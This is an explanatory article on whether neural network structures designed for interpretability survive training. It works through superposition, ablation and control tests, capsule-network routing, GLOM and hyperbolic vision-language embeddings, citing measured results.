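# Do Neural Network Structures Designed for Interpretability Survive Large-Scale Training?

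## Structural priors and how to tell whether one has survived training

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks reach their outputs. Most interpretability researchers analyse a finished model. Others change the network's design before training so that some part of it will be easy to read afterwards, for example, by reserving a unit for a named concept or forcing most of the connections to zero. Training then improves the network's predictions by altering everything the designers left free, whether or not a person can follow the result. Researchers can use experiments to check whether the readable part still does its intended job after training, which good test scores don't show.

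### What training changes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The values the network computes from a particular input are its *activations*. A neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

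The training procedure is *gradient descent*. It needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how wrong the network is. In a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. For every weight w, the procedure works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step η the other way:

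w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

It repeats this over many batches of data. The rule uses only the loss. If a designer labels a unit "dog" in a diagram, the label has no effect on training unless something in the loss or the wiring gives it one.

The dominant design for language models is the transformer, a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a layer as two additions:

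h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it rather than replacing it, so whatever an early layer wrote stays available later unless something cancels it. Information can therefore pass a layer unchanged. Transformers have *bypass paths* by default, which are routes by which information reaches the output without being expressed in the designed structure, and designers have to take deliberate steps to close them.

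Transformers also contain *LayerNorm*, an operation that subtracts the mean from a vector of activations, divides by the standard deviation, and usually applies a learned rescaling. Shrinking every entry to a tenth of its size hardly changes the output, so a design that suppresses unwanted activations by making the whole vector small can lose its effect at the next LayerNorm.

### Superposition

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Many seem not to: the same neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming terms. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation has been *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping patterns of activation. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French".)

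*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network that compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recovered them through a ReLU. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

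Storing the features this way makes them interfere with each other. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and one feature is active at strength 1. The reading for each of the other features is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active one, which is 0.31 for the two neighbours and −0.81 for the two directions across. The ReLU erases the negative readings, and the network can subtract a constant to remove the 0.31s. If two non-neighbouring features are active together, however, the reading for each is 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The scheme works only because features are rarely active together. It also makes the individual units hard for a person to interpret, since each of the two hidden dimensions helps store at least four of the five features.

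Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is a great deal of room for features to overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes from this that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

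Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and note that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, though he grants that the figure depends on what counts as one thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that one neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at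 once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

If Cammarata is even partly right, it is harder to show that designing a network for readability works. Readable neurons in such a network are little evidence for the design if an ordinary network would have had them too.

### Building structure in

The argument for designing models to be interpretable, rather than analyzing them after training, is that analysis is often approximate. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that many tools for studying finished models rely on a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few features, but it never reproduces those activations exactly. An explanation drawn from it applies to the model only as far as the two agree.

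Some large laboratories have scaled back their efforts to fully reverse-engineer trained models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes this shift in Google DeepMind's team, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar one at Anthropic. Because both teams moved to nearer-term safety work on existing models, their shift only slightly strengthens the case for built-in structure and does not amount to an endorsement of it.

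Gao and colleagues call a design intrinsically interpretable when its readable parts are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. They sort these designs into five families.

| Design family | What the designer sets up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Operations with a plain mathematical meaning | Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, with a learnable one-variable curve on each connection | Less expressive power, slower training |
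| Concept alignment | Units that stand for concepts people can name | Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer | Capacity spent on human categories, extra supervision |
| Representational decomposability | Separate subspaces for separate factors | Backpack language models, which add up several "sense vectors" per word | Hard to enforce without losing flexibility |
| Explicit modularization | A router that picks sub-networks for each input | Mixture-of-experts models | Routing complicates training |
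| Latent sparsity induction | Pressure towards few active weights or neurons | Weight-sparse transformers | Difficult optimization, possible loss of robustness |

The table has no separate row for hyperbolic vision-language models, which place images and captions in a curved space suited to hierarchies. They are closest to representational decomposability because they also constrain geometry.

The survey acknowledges that researchers have tested most of these architectures only at small or moderate sizes, and that scaling them to billions of parameters (weights) increases memory use and makes training unstable. It also acknowledges that a network can score well on sparsity and modularity, which are easy to measure, while its features remain polysemantic.

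### Hard constraints and soft biases

A *structural prior* is a feature of a network's design, fixed before training, that favours some internal organizations over others. Some structural priors are *hard constraints*, which the network cannot violate. The standard example is the convolutional network, used in image recognition. It is a fully connected network with the connections between distant pixels deleted and the remaining weights forced to be the same at every position. Training cannot restore the deleted connections.

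A *soft bias* only adds a preference, which training can override. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains it with a polynomial, a curve built from powers of x with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. The loss has two parts:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Because γʲ grows with j, the penalty is larger for high powers than for low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, training leaves the coefficients of the high powers at zero, although the model could use them. If the data follow a curve, training gives a high power a nonzero coefficient as soon as the gain in fit exceeds the penalty. The same tradeoff applies to any penalty meant to keep a network readable.

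Hard constraints preserve a network's form more reliably, because a weight held at zero stays at zero. But they guarantee only the wiring, so training can still use the remaining weights for whatever lowers the loss.

### Three outcomes for a unit named "dog"

A designer might build a network that sorts photographs by setting, such as park, street or kitchen, and reserve one unit for "dog". An added loss term pushes the unit above 0.5 when the picture contains a dog and below 0.5 when it doesn't. After training, the unit is on the correct side of 0.5 for every photograph. At least three different networks could produce this result.

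In one case, the structure *persists*. The unit activates for dogs, later layers use that activation as evidence for a park, and raising it by hand makes the network process the picture as if it contained a dog.

In another case, training has *repurposed* the unit. It still exceeds 0.5 for every dog, but it reads 0.7 when the dog is on tiles and 0.95 when the dog is on grass, and later layers rely on the difference. The unit labeled "dog" now also carries information about grass. Researchers call this extra information *leakage*.

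The structure may instead *wash out*. The unit still detects dogs perfectly, but the later layers don't use its output, perhaps because a bypass path already gives them all the information they need. Setting the unit to zero then changes no answers.

All three networks might sort 95% of photographs correctly, so a benchmark score can't show which one a person is looking at. A benchmark compares outputs with right answers, and many internal arrangements give the same outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper on causal models, argues that two networks can agree on all observed data and still behave differently when someone changes an internal variable. An overseer with a "dog" dial would want to make that kind of change.

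### What to expect from training

One view is that training will bypass any structure that increases the loss, because the designer constrains only a small part of the network and gradient descent adjusts the rest. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that trained networks often have several separate mechanisms for what should be one function, and that these become tangled with mechanisms that should be independent. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), explains why representations that capture each regularity once and keep independent factors apart are likely to be uncommon, since few of the representations that solve a given problem meet such a demanding requirement.

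Training may still reach a rare solution, because gradient descent does not draw solutions at random and a structural prior is meant to change which ones it reaches.

The opposite expectation is that structure will survive if it places little burden on the network or fits the data. Wilson offers the better-measured evidence, citing experiments with residual pathway priors, which turn a hard architectural constraint into a soft preference. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry became almost perfectly symmetric after very little data, and did as well as networks with the symmetry built in. When the data had only approximate symmetry, or none, the soft version clearly beat the hard one because it could depart from the symmetry.

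That is good evidence about symmetry, but it is less clear how far it applies to named concepts, since rotational symmetry holds exactly for molecules, while "dog" is a human category with vague boundaries. Both camps accept that whether a structure survives training depends on how much it raises the loss. They disagree about how often structures that people can read raise it little enough to survive.

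### Four tests

The quickest test is *ablation*, which means removing the structure from the trained model, or replacing its activations with zero, an average, or values from another input, and seeing what changes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this to the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the average loss by only 2.9%, so most of those activations contributed little, though an average can hide heavy damage on a few inputs. If ablating the dog unit changes nothing, that suggests washing out, but Barez and colleagues warn that many behaviours run through redundant pathways, so a second pathway may be enough when the first is removed. If the answers do change, the unit matters, but the result doesn't show whether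 it carries a dog signal or a grass signal, because ablation removes both.

Ablation also cannot show that the prior produced the structure. For that, researchers need a *matched control*, a model trained identically but without the structural prior. If the control develops an equally good dog unit, the prior wasn't needed. Cammarata describes a comparison that comes close to a matched control. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, he and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. After architectural improvements, with model size and training data unchanged, he counts 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. The original architecture is still messy when he retrains it, so better tools are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But he changed several things at once, so the comparison shows only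 their combined effect. A strict control changes one thing, and it needs several training runs of each design, because two runs of the same design can differ by chance. For a frontier model, that means paying repeatedly for the most expensive part of the work, which is the main reason matched controls tend to be small.

For structures with named units, *shuffled or random labels* are a sharper control. Researchers retrain the network with "dog" assigned to photographs at random, as often as before, and change nothing else. If the network still classifies settings as accurately, its accuracy never depended on the unit meaning "dog". If a readability score also stays high, the score was measuring something other than meaning. A drop in accuracy shows that the true labels helped, but not that the unit carries only the information its label names, because leakage can occur even with correct labels.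 Structures without names need a different random baseline, such as an arbitrary hierarchy in place of the real one. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in activation space for a similar reason.

Each of these tests describes one model at one size. The last test is to *follow a measure across model sizes*, because rankings can change as models grow. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best performer at one size was not always the best at another.

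The choice of measure matters as much as the range. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss from the Goodfire experiment as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share of neurons fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the necessary number, which matters more to a person who has to read the neurons one by one, rose about twentyfold.

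Part of such a trend may have nothing to do with scale, because models in a public family may also differ in training data and training length. The trend also stops at the largest model anyone has measured, which for most designed structures is far smaller than the systems people most want to oversee.

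## Capsule networks and the parse tree

Capsule networks are one of the older attempts at readable structure, and few large systems use them now. They are still a good first case because their designers described in advance what the structure should look like after training, and other researchers later measured whether it was there.

The structure was a *parse tree*, a term from grammar for a diagram that divides a whole into its parts, and those parts into smaller ones. A face contains a nose, for example, and a nose contains nostrils. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, wanted a network that would form a new tree for each image. They built it from *capsules*, groups of neurons that each represent one type of object or part. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length, between 0 and 1, gives the probability that the object or part is present. The vector's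 direction describes properties such as position, size and tilt. Active capsules are the nodes of the tree, and strong connections between capsules in neighbouring layers are its branches. If this worked, a person could see which parts the network had detected and which object it had assigned them to.

### Routing-by-agreement

The branches have to change from image to image, while a network's weights stay fixed after training. Sabour and colleagues therefore added *coupling coefficients*, which the network recomputes for every image by a procedure called *routing-by-agreement*:

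1. Each lower capsule i multiplies its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. The result, ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, is a prediction of what higher capsule j should output.
2. Each lower capsule divides its influence among the higher capsules using coefficients cᵢⱼ that add up to 1. At first they are all equal.
3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions, weighted by the coefficients: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ. A "squashing" function then brings the length below 1 and leaves the direction alone: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · sⱼ/|sⱼ|.
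4. The network measures agreement as the scalar product ûⱼ|ᵢ · vⱼ, which is large when the prediction and the result point the same way. It adds this to a running score bᵢⱼ, which started at zero.
5. A softmax turns the scores into new coefficients that again add up to 1, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), and the procedure returns to step 3. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes.

Suppose there are two lower capsules, for a triangle and a rectangle, and two higher ones, for a house and a sailboat. If an image shows the shapes arranged like a roof and a wall, both lower capsules predict the same house vector, (1, 0). But their predictions for the sailboat conflict, with the triangle capsule predicting (0, 1) and the rectangle capsule predicting (0, −1).

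On the first pass every coefficient is 0.5. The house sum is (1, 0), which the squashing function shortens to (0.5, 0). The two sailboat predictions cancel, so the agreement is 0.5 for the house and 0 for the sailboat. The softmax then gives the house a new coefficient of e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.62.

| Pass | Coupling to house | Coupling to sailboat | Length of house vector | Length of sailboat vector |
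|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

If someone rearranged the shapes into a sail and a hull, the sailboat predictions would agree and the coefficients would shift toward the sailboat. If the coefficients didn't change between images, the network would have fixed wiring.

However, no term in the training loss directly rewards the shift. The loss pushes the length of each class's top capsule above 0.9 when the class is present and below 0.1 when it is absent, and a small extra term rewards the network for reconstructing the image from the top capsule. The tree is therefore a soft bias, and training can settle on matrices for which the coefficients hardly move.

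### Early results

The 2017 network had a single routing step, from 1,152 small capsules to ten large ones, one for each digit. It misclassified 0.25% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with over four times as many parameters. Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on digits that they had only shifted, then tested them on affNIST, where the digits are also rotated and stretched. The capsule network got 79% right, compared with 66% for the convolutional one.

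Their results already suggested that routing wasn't responsible for all of this. With one pass the coefficients stay equal, so there is effectively no routing. Without the reconstruction term, one pass gave an error rate of 0.34% on MNIST and three passes gave 0.35%. Routing did help with pairs of heavily overlapping digits, where three passes cut the error rate from 7.5% to 5.2%.

### Looking for the tree

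A single routing step can represent little hierarchy. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 architectures with one to eight routing layers. They trained 81 on affNIST and 40 on CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They reasoned that in a real parse tree the coefficients should depend on the image, and that a capsule's length should stay the same when an object turns or moves, since the object is still there.

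For the first test, they measured how much each coefficient varied across images. They compared this with an ideal in which a capsule sends its whole output to one higher capsule at a time and uses every higher capsule equally often. The table gives averages over ten runs of training a network with four routing layers on affNIST.

| Capsule layer | Capsules | Dead capsules | Variation in outgoing couplings, as a share of the ideal |
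|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 3 | 16 | 9.0 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 10.1 | 38% |
| 5 (digits) | 10 | 0 | none (last layer) |

A dead capsule is one whose length stays near zero for every image. Mitterreiter and colleagues call the routing in layers 2 and 3 almost static because it varies over fewer than two effective destinations per capsule.

"Almost static" is a little strong for couplings that vary by 25 to 30% of the ideal, and the ideal is demanding, since a nose nearly always belongs to a face. Their other findings are harder to dismiss. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so if they stood for parts, every digit contained every part. Even in that layer, before any routing, capsule lengths changed when the researchers rotated, sheared, scaled or moved a digit, and larger distortions changed them more. The CIFAR10 results looked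 worse. In a network with 32 capsules per layer, 53% to 81% of the capsules in the middle layers were dead, and the couplings varied by only 19% to 27% of the ideal.

The study also included a control in which every coefficient was fixed at the same value. On the affNIST digits, the fixed version was three to eight percentage points more accurate than routing in all 21 of the best architectures. Mitterreiter and colleagues present this as a general result, but their figures for the CIFAR10 photographs don't support that. Routing did as well or better in all 21 of the architectures listed for CIFAR10, and three of the deeper networks fell to between 13% and 21% accuracy without it. On photographs, then, routing did something useful other than building a parse tree, which is closer to repurposing than to washing out.

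### Why capsules starve

The dead capsules follow from how gradient descent treats a capsule below the top layer. The two relevant gradients are:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂ûⱼ|ᵢ) · uᵢᵀ

∂L/∂uᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼᵀ · (∂L/∂ûⱼ|ᵢ)

The first equation implies that a capsule's outgoing weights barely change when its output uᵢ is close to zero. The second implies that the output gets almost no signal to lengthen when those weights are close to zero. Once both are small, neither can make the other grow. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked capsule lengths through training and never saw a dead capsule recover.

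The top layer avoids this problem because the loss acts on it directly. If the capsule for "7" is too short on a picture of a 7, the loss pushes it to lengthen, and that push doesn't weaken as the capsule gets shorter. Lower layers receive only the training signal that passes down through the layers above them.

The softmax adds to the problem because each lower capsule's coefficients sum to 1, so the higher capsules share a fixed total and some receive almost none of it. In a transformer's attention module, the weights instead sum to 1 for each receiving position, which Mitterreiter and colleagues credit with avoiding the problem. The original squashing function also shrinks short vectors sharply, turning a length of 0.1 into 0.01. Mitterreiter and colleagues replaced it with a gentler function that gives 0.095, but capsules still died.

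This limits depth, and a tree with many levels needs many layers. Capsules died in the added layers. In their best affNIST network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead, so nearly everything the network had extracted from the image had to pass through the other three. On CIFAR10, the best accuracy was 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six.

Capsules also died under other routing rules. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, tested three other rules at depths of one to ten layers on five small datasets, and found more dead capsules as the networks got deeper. One ten-layer network, trained to tell ten dog breeds apart, started with many active capsules. After 50 passes through the data, all of them were dead and its accuracy was 11.9%, barely above chance. The most resilient rule was self-routing, which drops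 the agreement step and lets a small trained network set the coefficients, but it did not improve with depth either.

The number of parameters was a separate obstacle. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the original design's routing layer needs 1.5 million parameters for MNIST and would need about 44 billion for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

### Hinton's diagnosis and GLOM

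Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of capsules, had already traced the weakness to a different cause in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021). Each capsule is reserved for one type of part, which forces a choice about what counts as a type. If one capsule covers both car headlights and eyes, for example, its activity can't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face. If they have separate capsules, the network can't use the similarity between how a headlight relates to a car and how an eye relates to a face. If Hinton is right, keeping the capsules alive would not be enough to fix the design.

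His proposal, GLOM, drops both the reserved capsules and the routing. Each small patch of the image gets a column of vectors, one per level, which for a patch of a face might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. All columns share the same weights. At each time step, every vector becomes a weighted average of four things:

- a prediction computed from the level below
- a prediction computed from the level above
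- its own previous value
- an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, weighted towards those most similar to it

The last term pulls similar neighbours together until all the patches of a nose have nearly the same vector at the nose level. Hinton calls a group of matching vectors an island, and each island is a node of the parse tree. A person would read the tree by looking for matching vectors at each level.

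Hinton had not built GLOM, which he described as an imaginary system. Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022), in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, built a highly simplified version, and the islands formed with supervised training. However, *FedPartWhole* (2024) reports that Agglomerator, an implementation of GLOM, fails on complex images such as those in ImageNet. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still call a working implementation elusive. They show their own network dividing a face into five levels, but leave the quantitative results to a later paper.

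### Later repairs to the routing

Other researchers have kept the capsules and tried to fix the routing, mostly by addressing the vanishing gradients. In *Capsule Networks with Residual Pose Routing*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pass each lower capsule's vector directly to the next layer, which gives gradients a direct path back. This might also let information move up without the network assigning any part to a whole. In *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, Sahu and Altahhan (2024) remove the least informative channels that feed the capsules. On CIFAR10, this raised the accuracy of a network with seven intermediate capsule layers from 10%, which is chance, to 79%. But the same design with no intermediate layers and no pruning already scored 77%, so adding the layers and pruning gained only two percentage points.

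Capsule networks are still tested at small scale. *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) claims remarkable scalability for a new routing rule, but its largest model has 10.9 million parameters, compared with 8.2 million in the 2017 network. *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* claims the best capsule results so far on Imagenette, which has full-sized ImageNet pictures but only ten classes.

In *ParseCaps*, Geng, Wang and Xu (2024) make the most direct attempt to restore the tree. They use a variant of softmax that sets weak couplings to exactly zero, and give each successive layer fewer, larger capsules. They don't require each capsule to have a single parent, because that requirement lost features and caused overfitting, and they acknowledge that the result isn't a strict tree. Their main datasets are medical, with between 200 and about 3,000 images.

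As part of their evidence that the tree-like structure helps, they report 84.3% accuracy on affNIST, against 79.0% for a baseline they describe as having the new routing without the tree-like layers. That baseline's accuracies, 99.23% on MNIST and 79% on affNIST, are identical to those Sabour and colleagues published for the original capsule network in 2017, so it may not be a matched control. Accuracy on distorted digits is also weak evidence of a tree, since Mitterreiter and colleagues reached 92% on a similar test with every coupling fixed.

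### How far the negative result reaches

Mitterreiter and colleagues showed that the 2017 design, trained in the usual way, doesn't form a parse tree. Their evidence covers many network sizes and two datasets, and several independent measurements agree. They also predict that capsule networks of this kind most likely can't scale beyond toy examples. Their gradient analysis explains why a dead capsule stays dead, but it doesn't prove that capsules must die. Sahu and Altahhan found that a network with ten capsules per layer kept working with more than 30 intermediate layers and no pruning, while one with twenty capsules per layer failed at seven intermediate layers.

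No one has shown that it is impossible for any architecture to form such a tree. Mitterreiter and colleagues studied only the original routing, though they expect similar problems in other softmax-based versions. They also note that capsules have no formal definition, which makes it hard even to state a general impossibility result.

Tests of the repairs haven't shown the opposite either. Sahu and Altahhan counted live capsules and measured accuracy, and Geng and colleagues added pictures of what individual capsules respond to. Neither group measured whether the couplings change from image to image, which they could have done without further training.

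## Hyperbolic embeddings in vision-language and language models

Hyperbolic vision-language models map each image and each caption to a point in a curved space. They are designed so that a person can tell how general a concept is from how close it lies to the centre. In 2026, two research groups measured trained models, and both found that the models use almost none of the curvature.

### Why trees fit a curved space

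An *embedding* is a vector that represents an item, such as a word or a photograph, so that related items are close together. Trees are hard to embed because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. If the root has three children and each node below it has two, level ℓ has 3 × 2^(ℓ−1) nodes.

Suppose we draw each level of the tree on a circle whose radius equals the level's number. In a flat plane, the circumference is 2πr, which soon becomes far smaller than the number of nodes in the level. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (e^r − e^−r)/2, so it grows exponentially, as the number of nodes does.

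| Level and radius | Nodes at that level | Flat circumference | Hyperbolic circumference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 48 | 31 | 466 |
| 10 | 1,536 | 63 | 69,198 |

At level 10, neighbouring nodes are 0.04 apart on the flat circle and 45 apart on the hyperbolic one. At level 1, the two circles are almost the same size because hyperbolic space is nearly flat near its centre.

Extra dimensions give a flat space more room, but some trees still can't fit without distorting their distances. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (Sinha, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a parent with three children, each at distance 1 from it, so that any two children are 2 apart. In flat space, the parent must then be the midpoint between the first and second children and also between the second and third. This puts the first and third children at the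 same point, although they should be 2 apart.

Nickel and Kiela (2017) turned this geometry into a machine learning method in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*. They embedded the nouns of WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and measured how highly each word's true relatives ranked among its neighbours. The average rank, where 1 is perfect, was 4.9 with five hyperbolic dimensions and 1,157 with 200 flat ones. Another flat method, which also had information about which word in each pair was more general, reached 91. The hyperbolic method didn't need that information because the root of a tree settles near the centre, where it is fairly close to everything else.

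These differences are large, but Nickel and Kiela fitted their vectors directly to the word pairs of a known hierarchy. A vision-language model learns from photographs and captions and is not given the hierarchy.

### How MERU and its successors add curvature

Work on hyperbolic vision-language models starts from CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Training with a *contrastive loss* moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs in the batch further apart. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, so only its direction carries information.

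Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, let the length carry information too. Their model, MERU, works as follows:

1. Ordinary flat encoders turn an image or caption into a vector v.
2. An *exponential map* places v on a curved surface. It keeps the direction and stretches the length: x = v · sinh(√c |v|) / (√c |v|). The number c sets the curvature, which is −c.
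3. The contrastive loss compares images and captions by their distance along the surface, (1/√c) · arcosh(c(x₀y₀ − x·y)). Here x₀ = √(1/c + |x|²) is an extra coordinate that keeps the point on the surface.
4. An *entailment loss* gives each caption a cone that opens away from the centre, and penalizes the network if the matching image lies outside it.

The half-aperture of a caption's cone, meaning the angle between its axis and its edge, is

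aper(x) = arcsin(2K / (√c |x|)), with K = 0.1

The entailment loss depends on the angle between two directions from the caption, one pointing straight outward and the other pointing to the image. The loss is the amount by which this angle exceeds the half-aperture, or zero if it doesn't. Cones are wide near the centre and narrow further out. Training is meant to place a general caption such as "a dog" near the centre, with many photographs in its cone, and a detailed caption further out, with few.

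The curvature of MERU's embedding space is mostly a soft bias. Training starts with the curvature parameter c at 1 and adjusts it by gradient descent, but Desai and colleagues clamp it between 0.1 and 10 to keep training stable. The lower limit is a hard constraint that prevents the space from becoming completely flat. Desai and colleagues trained MERU on 12 million image-caption pairs and described the resulting space as highly interpretable.

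HyCoCLIP (2025) adds phrases that describe regions of an image, and uses cones to place the whole image under its regions and the full caption under its phrases. PHyCLIP (2026) splits the embedding into 64 small hyperbolic spaces, each with its own learned curvature. All of these models compute mostly in flat space, because they use curvature only from the final map onward.

### Curvature relative to distance

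The value of c alone is not enough to determine whether a model uses hyperbolic geometry. Even a strongly curved space behaves like a flat one if all the model's points lie close enough to the centre, just as a flat map works for a town because the town is small compared with the Earth.

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, therefore combine the curvature with the radius ρ, the length of the vector x after the map:

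u = √c · ρ

H(u) = u / asinh(u)

The function asinh is the inverse of sinh. H(u) is the factor by which the exponential map stretches distances around the centre, and it equals the ratio of hyperbolic to flat circumference in the earlier table. When H(u) is 1, the space behaves as if it were flat.

| u | asinh(u) | H(u) | Stretch compared with flat space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1987 | 1.007 | 0.7% |
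| 0.37 | 0.3620 | 1.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.84 | 0.7636 | 1.100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.8814 | 1.135 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 2.9982 | 3.335 | 234% |

A model with c = 1 and points at radius 0.2 has the same u as one with c = 0.1 and points at radius 0.63. Kim and colleagues treat u above 1 as a sign that a model has reached the clearly curved part of the space.

### Seven released models

Kim and colleagues examined seven checkpoints (saved copies of trained weights) that the original developers released. The largest have image encoders of about 300 million parameters.

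| Model | Checkpoints | Average u across types of input | Largest u for any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 3 | 0.173–0.279 | 0.292 |
| HyCoCLIP | 2 | 0.100–0.201 | 0.206 |
| PHyCLIP | 2 | 0.114–0.218 | 0.367 |

No image exceeded 0.37, so the map stretched distances by at most 2.2%. The curvature was also at or near its lower limit of 0.1 in every checkpoint.

That limit might have distorted the result, so Kim and colleagues retrained all three designs from scratch on 13.1 million image-caption pairs. They trained one version of each with the usual floor of 0.1 and another with a floor of 0.001, and kept everything else the same. The table gives averages over three runs of the base-size models.

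| Model | Final c (floor 0.1) | Final c (floor 0.001) | Image radius, before and after lowering the floor | Image u, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 0.297 → 0.178 |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.64 → 2.02 | 0.202 → 0.195 |
| PHyCLIP | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.65 → 1.56 | 0.206 → 0.187 |

The curvature fell further in all three. In HyCoCLIP, the vectors grew longer and offset the drop, so u hardly changed. Benchmark scores rose or fell only slightly. After HyCoCLIP lost nine-tenths of its remaining curvature, its scores for matching images with captions on COCO, a standard test set, rose by about 1 to 1.6 percentage points.

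### Looking for order along the radius

A nearly flat space can still order concepts from general to specific by their distance from the centre, and researchers had built flat embeddings with this kind of order before MERU. Kim and colleagues therefore tested for the order separately.

In the released base-size MERU, captions lie nearer the centre than images, as Desai and colleagues intended, with an average u of 0.183 compared with 0.264. But a network could produce that gap without learning which concept contains which, simply by making every caption vector a little shorter than every image vector.

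The shuffled-pair test separates these possibilities. It uses CIFAR-100, an image collection whose 100 classes each belong to a broader group, as maple trees belong to trees. Kim and colleagues counted how often a class had a longer vector than its own group, then repeated the count 10,000 times with classes and groups paired at random. If specific names merely tend to get longer vectors, the class will have the longer vector just as often in the random pairs.

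No released hyperbolic model beat its random pairings by a detectable amount. The largest gap was about five percentage points, in favor of the random pairings. Among the retrained base-size models, no design produced the same positive result in all three runs.

This test can't detect weak effects reliably. When Kim and colleagues planted an artificial ordering in the data, its effect had to reach about 13.5 percentage points before the test detected it 80% of the time. The test could easily have missed a real effect of five points. Other tests found small signals. In MERU, specific concepts tended to have slightly longer vectors than general ones within the same branch of the hierarchy. In several models, captions of whole images had longer vectors than captions of their regions more often than expected by chance.

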